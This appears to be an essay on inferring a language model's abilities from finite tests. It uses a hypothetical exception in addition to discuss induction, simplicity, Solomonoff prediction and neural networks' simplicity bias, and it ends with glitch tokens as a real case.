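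The evaluator could ask the model for 4,817 + 5. A correct answer would rule out this rival, but another rival has its exception at 4,818, and there is one for every other number nobody has tried.

### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But the first implies that emeralds not examined before 2050 are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

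Goodman's example shows that logical form can't be what makes an inference good, because "Every examined emerald has been green, so all emeralds are green" has the same form as the argument for grue.

Simplicity, in the sense of shortness of description, depends on the language of the description. Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date by defining a second word, *bleen*, for objects that are blue if someone examines them before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", and would find our word the artificial one. Similarly, if a language had a single verb for adding except when the first number is 4,817, its speakers would need an extra clause to describe ordinary addition.

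Saul Kripke applied the puzzle to rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called *quus*:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function that fits all your past answers as well as addition does but gives 5 here. Replying that you learned to add by counting the objects in two combined heaps doesn't settle the matter, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

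Goodman asks what we should predict, while Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you made it the case that you were following one rule rather than the other. The sceptic claims that nothing you have ever done or thought settles the question. The puzzle also introduces a standard of correctness, because the dispute is about which answer you *ought* to give.

Most claims about outputs raise only Goodman's problem. The model will give some answer to 4,817 + 5, whatever rule we say it is following. Kripke's problem arises when an evaluator calls a wrong answer a slip by a model that was really adding.

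### Quine's grammarian

The grammarian Quine imagines faces the same choice between descriptions, since many sets of rules fit a finite record of speech. Quine's requirements for a grammar also apply to the evaluator's description, which must include the 10,000 recorded answers and plausibly fit the model's other outputs, whether or not anyone observes them. The evaluator can't consult speakers' reactions to bizarre sentences, but someone with the weights can calculate that the probability of "58" after "23 + 34 =" is negligible. Many descriptions can still meet these requirements, and the grammarian chooses the simplest and counts whatever it allows as what "could" occur.

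Quine concludes that our basis for saying what could be is "what is plus simplicity of the laws whereby we describe and extrapolate what is".

Simplicity affects the choice of units as well as the choice of rules. Quine's grammarian cuts speech into whatever pieces allow the simplest rules for combining them. If the evaluator treats each whole number as a unit, the record is a table of up to 10,000 separate facts, which implies nothing about other sums. If the units are digits, a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying reproduce the whole record. They also give an answer for numbers of any length, because neither depends on which sums were in the test. The exception for 4,817 makes this description longer without accounting for any additional answer.

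Requiring plausibility isn't enough to choose between the two descriptions, because someone who took the exception seriously would find it just as plausible that later outputs would fit the description containing it. If users eventually ask for sums starting with 4,817, the model's answers could show that the plain description was wrong. If nobody ever asks, the two descriptions agree about every output the model ever produces, and only their simplicity distinguishes them.

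Quine's word "basis" can mean that simplicity is our evidence about some further fact, or that it is part of what "could" means. The second reading fits Quine's suspicion that "could" adds nothing to the record and the simplest laws. But it is awkward for an evaluator, because whether a model could get 4,817 + 5 wrong would then depend on the language used to describe its answers, even though anyone with a copy of the model could find out by giving it the sum.

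Quine's later essay *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) gave the grammarian more freedom. The grammarian may accept sentences that a speaker would find bizarre, such as "This stone is thinking about Vienna", and may even reject a sentence that someone actually said if this makes the rules noticeably simpler. Quine thought it would be regrettable to reject such sentences often. If the model got one of the 10,000 sums wrong, an evaluator interested in ability might similarly call it a slip and keep the plain description, but one interested in safety, like the household chatbot's testers, can't discard slips.

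In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) proposed starting from strings that are clearly sentences and strings that clearly are not, then using the simplest grammar that handles both to decide the doubtful cases. He admitted that this is a weak test for one language, since many grammars would pass it. The test becomes much stronger if a single theory must produce the grammars of all languages in the same way. An evaluator could likewise fix one form of description in advance and require it to work for many models. An exception invented for one model would then be harder to justify, although the models tested so far are only a sample.

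Kripke considered simplicity as an answer to his sceptic and rejected it. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses only once it is clear what fact each one asserts, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule a person meant. This objection applies to the claim that a model which answers 0 to 4,817 + 5 has made a mistake in following the rule of addition, but not to a prediction of the model's answer, because "it will answer 4,822" and "it will answer 0" are claims about definite events.

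### Do languages contain infinitely many sentences?

Linguists have disagreed for decades about how much a simple description can establish. Many hold that every human language has infinitely many sentences, although people have only produced finitely many. According to Chomsky, linguists make this assumption to simplify their descriptions. A grammar without rules that can apply repeatedly would be far too complex, and a grammar with such rules produces infinitely many sentences. He thought an arbitrary limit, such as a ban on sentences of a million words or more, would serve no useful purpose.

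Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, describes a device that tosses a fair coin. On heads it writes "great-" and tosses again, and on tails it writes "grandfather was a true pioneer" and stops. The device needs only two internal states, and its sentences have no maximum length. Allowing at most nine repetitions of "great-" makes the language finite and removes only one sentence in 1,024, but the device then needs at least ten states because it has to count the repetitions.

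How much simpler a description becomes without a limit on repetitions depends on how one measures complexity. A limit of a million repetitions would require over a million states, but in English it takes only the words "at most a million times". Measured in English, the unlimited description is only a few words shorter, which seems a weak reason to believe that there are infinitely many sentences.

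Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2010 that the usual case for infinitely many sentences in a language establishes nothing about the language itself, an objection Nefdt (2024) sets out in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*. The usual case is that any sentence can be made longer, so there is no longest one. For example, "very nice" is grammatical, so is "very very nice", and so on for any number of repetitions. Pullum (2012), in *Applying Logic*, points out that making this claim "for every natural number" of repetitions already assumes the conclusion, because one can *always* add another "very" and get a grammatical phrase only if there are infinitely many such phrases.

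They also showed that a rule which can apply to its own output doesn't guarantee infinitely many sentences. They constructed a grammar whose words let such a rule apply only once. They pointed out that a grammar can consist of statements that are true of each sentence, rather than rules for generating sentences. One such statement is that adverbs come before the adjectives they modify. These statements hold whether a language has a thousand sentences or infinitely many. An evaluator can make similar claims about addition. "The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers" may be true of every sum a model attempts, but it implies nothing about how many sums the model can do.

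The lack of a clear cut-off is also poor evidence that a set is infinite. *Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) considers sentences like "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", which one can keep extending with no obvious point where the result stops being English. The paper suggests that the set of English sentences may have a fuzzy edge instead of going on forever. Similarly, a model's accuracy at addition might decline gradually as the numbers get longer. There would then be no particular length at which it stopped being able to add, but that wouldn't mean it could add numbers of any length.

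One reply to Pullum and Scholz, which Nefdt attributes to Huybregts, distinguishes a procedure from its products. The procedure in a speaker's head may generate infinitely many sentences even if the speaker only ever produces some of them. This answers the objection that a language with finite output must have a finite grammar, but it doesn't show that the procedure has no limit, which is the point in dispute.

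Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, accepts the objection and looks for other evidence. He places a language between the finite set of sentences people know belong to it and the infinite set a grammarian's model projects. To narrow the gap, he asks what speakers need to express. For a community that needed only three basic statements, combined with "not", "and" and "or", 256 logically distinct sentences would be enough. On this approach, some languages might be finite and others infinite.

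In earlier work, Langendoen and Paul Postal took an argument from simplicity further. The simplest rule for joining sentences with "and" puts no limit on the number joined. They took this to include joining infinitely many at once, and concluded that a language has infinitely long sentences and more sentences than there are whole numbers. Langendoen acknowledges that few linguists accepted this. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why simplicity is good evidence for infinitely many sentences but not for infinitely long ones.

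It may be better to treat infinity as an idealisation. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) calls it a modelling choice, and observes that linguists risk arguing in a circle if they derive infinity from repeatable rules and then use it to justify those rules. Nefdt notes that population geneticists also model finite populations as infinite. But he adds that apparent artefacts of a model sometimes turn out to be real. Paul Dirac at first dismissed the negative-energy solutions of his equations as mathematical by-products, but they led him to predict a new particle, the positron. Nefdt concludes that Pullum's arguments leave the question open.

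If a language model has a length limit, "it adds" can't be a fully accurate description of what it could produce. Suppose the model can write at most 1,000 tokens and no token holds more than three digits. It then can't write a sum with more than 3,000 digits. "It adds" is still the simplest description of its test answers, but it covers numbers of any length and so implies infinitely many outputs that the model can't produce. The accurate description adds an exception, "unless the answer is too long". This exception has the same form as the one for 4,817, and the 10,000 answers support neither. The evaluator accepts the exception for length because of what they know about how the program works.

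### Could as a disposition

Perhaps, then, "could" refers to how a thing works, not how people describe it. A sugar cube is soluble because of its chemical structure, even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, a model could give a certain answer if its weights would produce it under the right prompt. On this view, there is a fact about how the model would answer 4,817 + 5 whether or not anyone asks, and our choice of language doesn't change that fact.

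Quine accepted dispositions as long as the circumstances were stated. Chomsky had objected that probabilities of uttering sentences were useless, because his probability of uttering a particular English sentence was indistinguishable from his probability of uttering a particular Japanese one. Quine replied that solubility would be just as useless if it meant the probability of dissolving, with no mention of water. He was interested in how speakers respond when someone presents them with a sentence and asks for their reaction. Likewise, the elicitation probability of a behaviour is useful only because it specifies a prompt.

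One of Kripke's three objections to explaining rules by dispositions is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. Kripke argues that we can't solve this by saying people would give the sum if they had larger brains and longer lives, because we have no idea what someone with an enlarged brain would do unless we assume they would go on adding. Similarly, the dispositions of the model with a limit of 1,000 tokens fit both addition and every rule that differs from addition only for sums that exceed that limit.

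Kripke also pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, their dispositions match a function other than addition. To call their answers mistakes, we must already know that they meant to add. He thought that machines have the same problem, because they can break down, and whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. The problem is worse for a language model, because its designers didn't write a procedure for addition that we could check its answers against.

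His last objection is that a disposition determines what someone *will* answer, whereas a rule determines what they *should* answer. According to Nefdt, Pullum takes a similar view of grammar. Pullum holds that a state of the brain, like a state of the earth's crust, can't be right or wrong, so the rules of grammar must describe the norms of a community of speakers.

These are serious objections to the claim that a model means addition by "+", but most of them barely affect claims about producible outputs. An evaluator can avoid the problem of infinitely many sums by stating a maximum length. Errors aren't a problem either, because a wrong answer is still an output. Arithmetic supplies the standard of correctness, so the evaluator can compare the model's answers with the true sums without deciding which rule the model was trying to follow. A problem remains for accounts of ability that depend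 on what a model was trying to do, such as Harding and Sharadin's.

### What the weights settle

Different causes can produce the same dispositions. Quine imagines two Danish schools that teach English with different grammar books. One book follows the Latin tradition and the other is a modern system, but both allow the same infinite set of sentences, and the pupils all end up speaking alike. Both sets of rules *fit* every pupil's speech, meaning they describe it correctly, but each set *guides* only the pupils who learned it.

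Quine criticized Chomsky's view that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules. If two grammars allow the same sentences, speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable can't show which grammar they follow. One grammar might divide a sentence ABC into AB and C, for example, while the other divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is correct doesn't help, since we don't yet know what would make either answer true. Quine suggested looking for other dispositions that could distinguish the grammars, such as which transformations of a sentence or which inferences speakers accept.

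An evaluator who cares only about outputs can ignore the difference between two procedures that give the same answer to every possible prompt. But a test can't distinguish such procedures from ones that agree only on the prompts tried so far. One model might add digit by digit, and another might have memorised all million sums of two numbers below 1,000. Both would pass a test made up of those sums, but the memorising model would have no stored answer for 4,817 + 5. Asking a model how it adds is no more conclusive than asking Quine's speakers, because its explanation is another output and may not describe the procedure that produced the sum.

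The weights and decoding settings determine a model's answer to every prompt, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An evaluator who has them can run the model on 4,817 + 5 and see whether the exception is real. They can also check every sum of two numbers below 1,000, which takes a million runs, or below 10,000, which takes 100 million. They don't need to assume anything about simplicity for the sums they have checked.

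However, there are $10^{40}$ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits. A computer that checked a billion pairs every second would take about $3 \times 10^{23}$ years. To reach a conclusion about all of them, the evaluator needs either a proof or an extrapolation. Proofs from the weights are sometimes possible. For example, Grivas and colleagues' program proved that certain tokens in some translation models could not rank first for any input. That worked because the question involved only the last step of the calculation. A proof that a model adds correctly would have to follow the numbers through the whole network.

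Without a proof, the evaluator can look for the parts of the network that do the adding. They might find a component that becomes active whenever a sum involves carrying, switch it off, and see the model make the errors one would expect. This would be good evidence that the model had not memorised its answers, and would make success with larger numbers more likely. But the evaluator would have watched the component on only a finite number of sums. "It carries" and "it carries unless the first number is 4,817" would fit those observations equally well, so the evaluator would again be relying on simplicity to choose between them.

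## What justifies preferring the simplest extrapolation?

An evaluator who has seen a model get 10,000 sums right will conclude that it adds correctly, and won't seriously consider that it does so except when the first number is 4,817. The first description is shorter and easier to use, but that doesn't obviously make it more likely to be true. In *Simplicity in scientific theories*, Sober (1998) separates three problems: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, why the difference should affect what we believe, and how much weight it should get relative to other considerations. He thinks it is easy to see why simple theories have practical and aesthetic appeal, but puzzling how simplicity could guide us to the truth.

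### Quine's four causes

Quine took up this puzzle in *On simple theories of a complex world* (1963). Scientists regard the simpler of two theories as more probable, not just more convenient. Anyone who draws a smooth curve through points on a graph expects new points to fall near it. The puzzle is that new points fall where they do regardless of our concepts, while simplicity seems to depend on the concepts we start from, as "grue" shows.

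Quine gave four causes of the preference for simplicity, including wishful thinking and people's tendency to notice simple patterns and miss complicated ones. For example, the gaps between words on a printed page sometimes line up by chance to form white streaks. The streaks people notice are always straight or gently curved, and a typesetter can make one vanish by making it crooked.

A third cause is how scientists design experiments. Suppose psychologists train a dog to respond to various stimuli and map which ones it treats as similar. A critic objects that the training created the pattern, so the psychologists train a second dog in a different order. If the two maps match, they have evidence that the pattern existed before the training and that the dogs are alike. If the maps differ, they have no evidence of an earlier pattern, so the method can only detect patterns that the dogs share.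 Similarly, if evaluators credit a model with an ability only when its success survives rewording, they can't discover an ability that depends on one particular phrase.

The last cause is that we score simple hypotheses generously. If someone reports a measurement as 5.2 and a later measurement gives 5.23, we say the new figure confirms the old one and adds detail. If they had reported 5.21, we would say they were wrong. The rounder figure is ten times likelier to be confirmed because we allow it ten times as much deviation. Quine thinks people treat simple hypotheses the same way, calling it a refinement when they have to add a parameter but a refutation when they have to change an existing one.

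He thought this explained the preference for simplicity and partly justified it. If our methods often can't confirm the more complex hypothesis, the simpler one has a better chance of confirmation. But he admitted that complex hypotheses are often just as easy to test, and that scientists still prefer the simple ones. He left open whether biased experiments and generous scoring were common enough to explain the whole role of simplicity in science.

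Generous scoring changes only what an evaluator counts as a mistake. If the model answers 0 to 4,817 + 5, the evaluator may say that "it adds" was right apart from one exception, but the user still has the wrong sum. Read strictly, "it adds" and "it adds unless the first number is 4,817" each specify exactly one answer to every sum. Neither allows more deviation than the other, so the comparison with 5.2 and 5.21 gives no reason to prefer "it adds".

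### A guarantee for short descriptions

Learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule that fits a sample will also fit new cases, offers something more definite. Suppose the evaluator writes down a list of hypotheses before the test, each of which predicts the model's answer to every sum. Take a hypothesis that is wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the sums. The probability that it matches all $m$ independently drawn test answers is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $|H|$ hypotheses on the list, the probability that any of the bad ones survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound that Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) use in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*:

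$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

A code of $L$ bits can name at most $2^L$ hypotheses. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, any hypothesis with an $L$-bit name that fits the whole sample has an error of at most

$$\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

If names differ in length, the bound holds for all hypotheses at once as long as no name is the beginning of another. For a 100-bit hypothesis, 10,000 sums and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the bound is 0.72%.

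When $L$ is zero, the list contains a single hypothesis and the bound becomes $\ln 20/m$, which is the rule of three again. For a test of 10,000 sums, each extra bit adds about 0.007 percentage points to the bound, because the hypothesis is chosen from a longer list.

| Hypothesis that fits all 10,000 answers | Bits | Upper limit on its error |
|---|---|---|
| The only one on the list | 0 | 0.03% |
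| A short description | 100 | 0.72% |
| A longer description | 1,000 | 7.0% |
| A very long description | 10,000 | 69% |
| A table of the 10,000 sums and answers | About 310,000 | None |

The table of answers was certain to fit because the evaluator copied it from the test, so its fit is no evidence about other sums. A 100-bit description had little chance of fitting by luck, because there are only about $10^{30}$ such descriptions and about $10^{33{,}000}$ possible records of 10,000 answers between 0 and 1,998.

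The derivation depends only on how many hypotheses can have short names, so it works for any code chosen before the test and doesn't prove that short hypotheses are more likely to be true. Suppose an evaluator uses a code in which the hypothesis with an exception for 4,817 takes 10 bits and plain addition takes 100. The hypothesis with the exception now has the better guarantee, 0.10% against 0.72%. Both guarantees are correct. The test drew its numbers from 0 to 999, where the two hypotheses give the same answers and so have the same errors.

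Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that every way of measuring description length corresponds to a probability distribution, with shorter descriptions getting higher probabilities. A hypothesis is therefore simple only relative to a code, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution.

Like the rule of three, the guarantee covers only new sums drawn in the same way as the old ones, so it places no limit on errors at 4,817.

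### Predicting from noisy data

Another reason to prefer simplicity is that test results usually contain noise. A model's measured accuracy at adding ten-digit numbers, for example, will vary slightly from test to test. Suppose an evaluator measures accuracy at ten different lengths of number. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten points, whereas a straight line will miss most of them. But the polynomial also fits the noise, so repeating the test could produce a very different curve. Statisticians call errors from fitting noise *variance*, and errors from using a curve too simple to fit the real pattern *bias*.

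Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, list several standard measures that balance fit against simplicity. Two of them are

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln\hat{L}, \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln\hat{L}$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $n$ is the number of observations and $\hat{L}$ is the highest probability the model can give the data. Lower scores are better. Under AIC, an extra parameter has to raise $\ln\hat{L}$ by more than 1 to earn its place. Under BIC with 10,000 observations, it has to raise it by more than 4.6. These are two different answers to Sober's question about how much simplicity should count.

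This defence works even if the world isn't simple. A line known to be slightly wrong can predict better than a curve of the correct form when there are too few data to estimate the curve's coefficients well.

Preferring the simplest extrapolation requires its simplifying assumptions to be roughly right. Dubova and colleagues say that if most new drugs do nothing, researchers may predict better by assuming that an untested drug does nothing. For aspirin, which has known effects on the body, researchers may do better to expect several side effects, although this assumption is less simple. There is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models with a few key variables. Yet researchers using overly simple models of brain activity have detected oscillations that weren't there.

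A penalty on parameters doesn't deal with the exception for 4,817 either. The family "it adds unless the first number is $N$, when it answers $A$" has two adjustable parameters, and AIC and BIC penalize both. But the single hypothesis with $N$ fixed at 4,817 and $A$ at 0 has none. It fits the 10,000 sums as well as plain addition does, so AIC and BIC give the two the same score.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

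In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that would apply to any sequence of data, with a preference for simplicity built in. It uses a *universal machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding such a machine $U$ random bits, so that any particular input $\rho$ of length $|\rho|$ has probability $2^{-|\rho|}$. The probability that the machine's output starts with the sequence $\sigma$ is

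$$Q_U(\sigma) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-|\rho|}$$

where the sum covers every input that makes $U$ produce $\sigma$ and contains no surplus bits at the end. The probability that the next bit is $b$ is then $Q_U(\sigma b)/Q_U(\sigma)$.

Suppose the evaluator records a 1 for each correct sum and now has 10,000 ones in a row. A program that prints 1 forever can be very short. One that prints 10,000 ones and then a 0 has to specify the number 10,000, which makes it longer and so less probable as a random input. On any ordinary machine, the method therefore predicts another 1.

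Solomonoff proved in 1978 that such predictions are reliable if the data come from an *effective* process, roughly one whose probabilities a computer can approximate. In the notation of Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, the guarantee for an effective source $S^*$ is

$$R(S^*, Q_U) \le -\log_2 W_U(S^*)$$

Here $R$ is the total expected error over the whole infinite sequence, in bits, compared with predicting from the true probabilities. The weight $W_U(S^*)$ is larger when $U$ can imitate the source with shorter codes. If the weight is $2^{-100}$, the total error cannot exceed 100 bits. If the source also has no randomness, the method loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

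$Q_U$ is a weighted average of all effective sources, so it assigns the data at least $W_U(S^*)$ times the probability that the true source assigns. Taking logarithms turns that factor into the bound.

The result depends on the choice of $U$. By the *invariance theorem*, the lengths of the shortest descriptions on two universal machines differ by at most a constant, because each machine can imitate the other with a fixed amount of extra code. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines, so on some universal machines the exception for 4,817 is simpler than plain addition. Evaluators only ever have finite records, and for any finite record, one can choose a machine that makes the description as short as one likes. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for a long time, and later came to regard the choice as a subjective but necessary way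 to include prior information.

Sterkenburg argues that, even with the machine settled, the guarantee doesn't justify a preference for simplicity, because it shows only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable when the source is effective. A theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that spread their prior over all effective sources with effective weights. *Any* Bayesian predictor with a countable list of hypotheses converges on the truth if the truth is on its list. So although Solomonoff's predictors favour simple sequences and are reliable, it doesn't follow that favouring simplicity is reliable.

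The two rival descriptions of the adding model show how little simplicity contributes. Suppose a Bayesian gives the exception for 4,817 a prior 1,000 times that of plain addition. If the model does add, the bound on the Bayesian's total error is only about 10 bits higher than it would be with equal priors. The Bayesian will make one bad prediction, when someone first asks for a sum starting with 4,817, and recover afterwards. But the guarantee only limits error over the long run, and the evaluator needed that first prediction to be right.

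Anyone who spreads a total probability of 1 over infinitely many hypotheses must give most of them tiny weights. Defenders of the simplest extrapolation might cite this constraint, but it doesn't determine which hypotheses get the large weights, and the one with an exception for 4,817 could be among them.

### Could it still be the best method available?

A better defence assumes that our methods of prediction are computable. Nature may not be, but any method that people can carry out has to be. In 2016, Sterkenburg found this version more promising. On every possible sequence, a weighted mixture of predictors loses at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more than any member with weight $w$, so a member with a weight of 1/1,024 can never get more than 10 bits ahead. If the mixture contained every method we could use, it would do almost as well as the best of them, whatever the world was like. Hans Reichenbach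 had defended induction similarly decades earlier, arguing that it succeeds wherever any method can.

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter explains why the defence fails, using an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build an infinite sequence by repeatedly computing its prediction for the next bit and choosing whichever bit it gives a probability of at most a half. This sequence is computable, so a simple program predicts it perfectly, yet the original predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step. No computable predictor can therefore match all the others on every sequence.

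Putnam's argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, but only because that predictor isn't computable. We can approximate its predictions, but we can never know how close the approximation is. Stopping the calculation after a fixed time gives a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to that. The advice to get as close as possible to the ideal predictor isn't much help either, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation to it for some choice of machine.

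According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that only science itself can show that scientific methods are the best way to learn about the world, and he accepted that this is circular. But a scientific defence of simplicity could fail, since researchers might find that simple hypotheses had a poor record in some field. Sterkenburg's circle is less informative, because the theorem holds equally well for any assumption built into the prior.

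### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* make the need for such assumptions precise. There are 128 strings of seven bits, so there are $2^{128}$ possible rules that assign 0 or 1 to every string. If a learner sees the correct values for 64 strings and has to predict the rest, exactly $2^{64}$ rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen string, half of those rules give 0 and half give 1. Averaged over these rules, every method of prediction is right half the time, whether it always picks the simplest rule or the most complicated.

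The usual reply is that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible rules. There are fewer than $2^{100}$ descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one rule in 268 million can be described that briefly. The theorem's average therefore consists almost entirely of rules with no pattern worth finding. Real data contain patterns, and a learner that looks for them does worse on patternless rules, which it would not have predicted anyway.

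Whether a preference for simplicity is justified then depends on the part of the world that interests the evaluator. The rules there must be simple by the same measure the learner uses, since a code can be chosen to make almost any rule short. Sterkenburg argues that because every method people can use has restrictive assumptions, one should ask what they are and which kinds of data they suit. For language models, that means looking at how neural networks generalise.

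### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

The number of parameters in a neural network is evidently a poor measure of how complicated its behaviour will be. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and by the usual reasoning about noise they should predict badly. Yet in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the training set.

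Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis proposed an explanation in 2018. If one sets a network's weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others. They found, as Mingard and colleagues report, that the probability $P(f)$ of a function $f$ had an upper limit that fell exponentially with its complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. To measure complexity, they listed the function's outputs as a string of zeros and ones and used a standard compression method to see how far the string could be shortened.

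That result didn't show that the bias *causes* good predictions, since the researchers couldn't vary it much and some other property of the networks might have been responsible. Mingard and colleagues varied it by using networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units, whose behaviour changes with the spread of the initial random weights. The networks strongly favour simple functions when the spread is 1, but at 8 they enter a chaotic regime in which the preference is weaker. The team drew 100 million random settings of the weights to measure the bias. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings, starting from 1,000 different initial settings, and tested them on the other 64.

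When the target function was simple, the networks with the strong bias made clearly fewer mistakes than those with the weak one. A learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the 64 examples did no better than chance. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

The chaotic networks had a weaker bias, but they still produced the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as an average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, and a learner without a strong enough preference for simplicity nearly always ends up with a complicated function. In the networks with a spread of 1, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so every level of complexity was about equally likely.

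Another experiment, with 100 training strings, limited the complexity of the functions a learner could choose. All the learners did best when the limit matched the complexity of the target. As the limit rose beyond that, the random learner's error grew linearly, as the bound for short descriptions predicts. The error of the strongly biased networks hardly changed, because they rarely chose the complicated functions the higher limit allowed.

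The cancellation matters for exceptions too. Suppose a model's training gave each possible behaviour a probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Naming a first number below 10,000 takes about 14 bits. If the rest of the exception takes another 6, then addition with the exception "unless the first number is 4,817" is about a million times less probable than plain addition. But the exception could use any of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, and together these versions have nearly 1% of the probability of plain addition. A preference for simplicity can therefore justify dismissing any one exception that a sceptic names and still leave a real chance that some exception exists.

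### From small networks to large language models

There is fairly good evidence that training keeps this bias in small networks. In a 2023 version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard and colleagues combined the probabilities from random weights with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and predicted the main trends in the functions that the trained networks found. They also cite a comparison across many data sets and network designs, in which ordinary training found functions with roughly the same probabilities as choosing weights at random until they fit the training data.

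Whether it carries over to large language models is much less certain. The researchers could list all 128 outputs of a function and compress the list, but no one can list a language model's outputs for all $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Their networks also learned one function from error-free examples, while a language model learns from text that contains mistakes and contradictions, and companies then train it further on other goals. Sterkenburg cites a 2023 study by Bhattamishra and colleagues on simplicity bias in transformers, but that study also used functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

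Sterkenburg is also sceptical of the larger claim. Mingard and colleagues see a resemblance between Solomonoff's method and networks that favour simple functions, and suggest exploring the connection. Sterkenburg considers their finding interesting and possibly important, but thinks they found a preference for functions that one family of compression methods can shorten. Calling this preference a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity doesn't explain why it suits real data.

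Even if large models have a similar bias, what is simple for a network may not be what the evaluator has in mind. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. For example, the simplest description of BERT's results on tests of logical inference was that it could reason, but it used rules of thumb such as looking for shared words, which were simpler to learn. The network's bias towards simplicity therefore made the evaluator's simple extrapolation less safe. Mingard and colleagues saw a mild form of this, since the function that their strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the intended one.

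So a network's bias supports "it adds" only if addition is simple for that network, compared with the alternatives that fit its training text. If most sums in the text have two or three digits, storing many of the answers might be simpler for the model than learning to carry. The evaluator would then have reason to doubt "it adds" for long numbers, however short the description is. The evaluator would still have reason to dismiss an exception at 4,817, because nothing in ordinary text or in the design of these networks would single out that number. This is a better reason than the length of the exception's description, and the evaluator can check it by finding out what the developers trained the model on.

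## When does the simplest extrapolation go wrong?

In early 2023, when users asked ChatGPT to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". ChatGPT's ability to repeat words therefore had a real exception, though it sounds as contrived as the one for 4,817. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described this and many similar failures in OpenAI's models. Researchers now call the vocabulary entries that trigger such failures *glitch tokens*.

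Rumbelow and Watkins found the problem tokens by accident while grouping tokens that the model represents by similar lists of numbers. The same odd strings kept turning up near the middle of the whole collection. They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens at a temperature of 0, and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. ChatGPT stalled on many of them, and GPT-3 replied with evasions, unrelated words or insults ("You're a jerk").

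The likely cause is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from text scraped from the web, including usernames and back-end text from online shops, but trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Some strings therefore had their own token but hardly ever appeared in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) defines glitch tokens as those that are nearly or entirely absent from training. GPT-4 misread one such token, " davidjl", which may come from the name of a Reddit user who, as Willison (2023) notes, had made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

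An evaluator who drew 1,000 tokens at random from the vocabulary would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the 133 strangest. Drawing 1,000 prompts from ordinary text would probably have included none, because ordinary text lacks these strings. The upper limit on the failure rate calculated from those prompts would be correct for ordinary text, but the claim that the model can repeat whatever you type would still be false.

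The best reason for dismissing the exception at 4,817 is that nothing in the training text sets that number apart. The same reasoning would have failed for "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was unusual because it was absent from the training text. An evaluator could have foreseen the problem only by comparing the model's vocabulary with that text.

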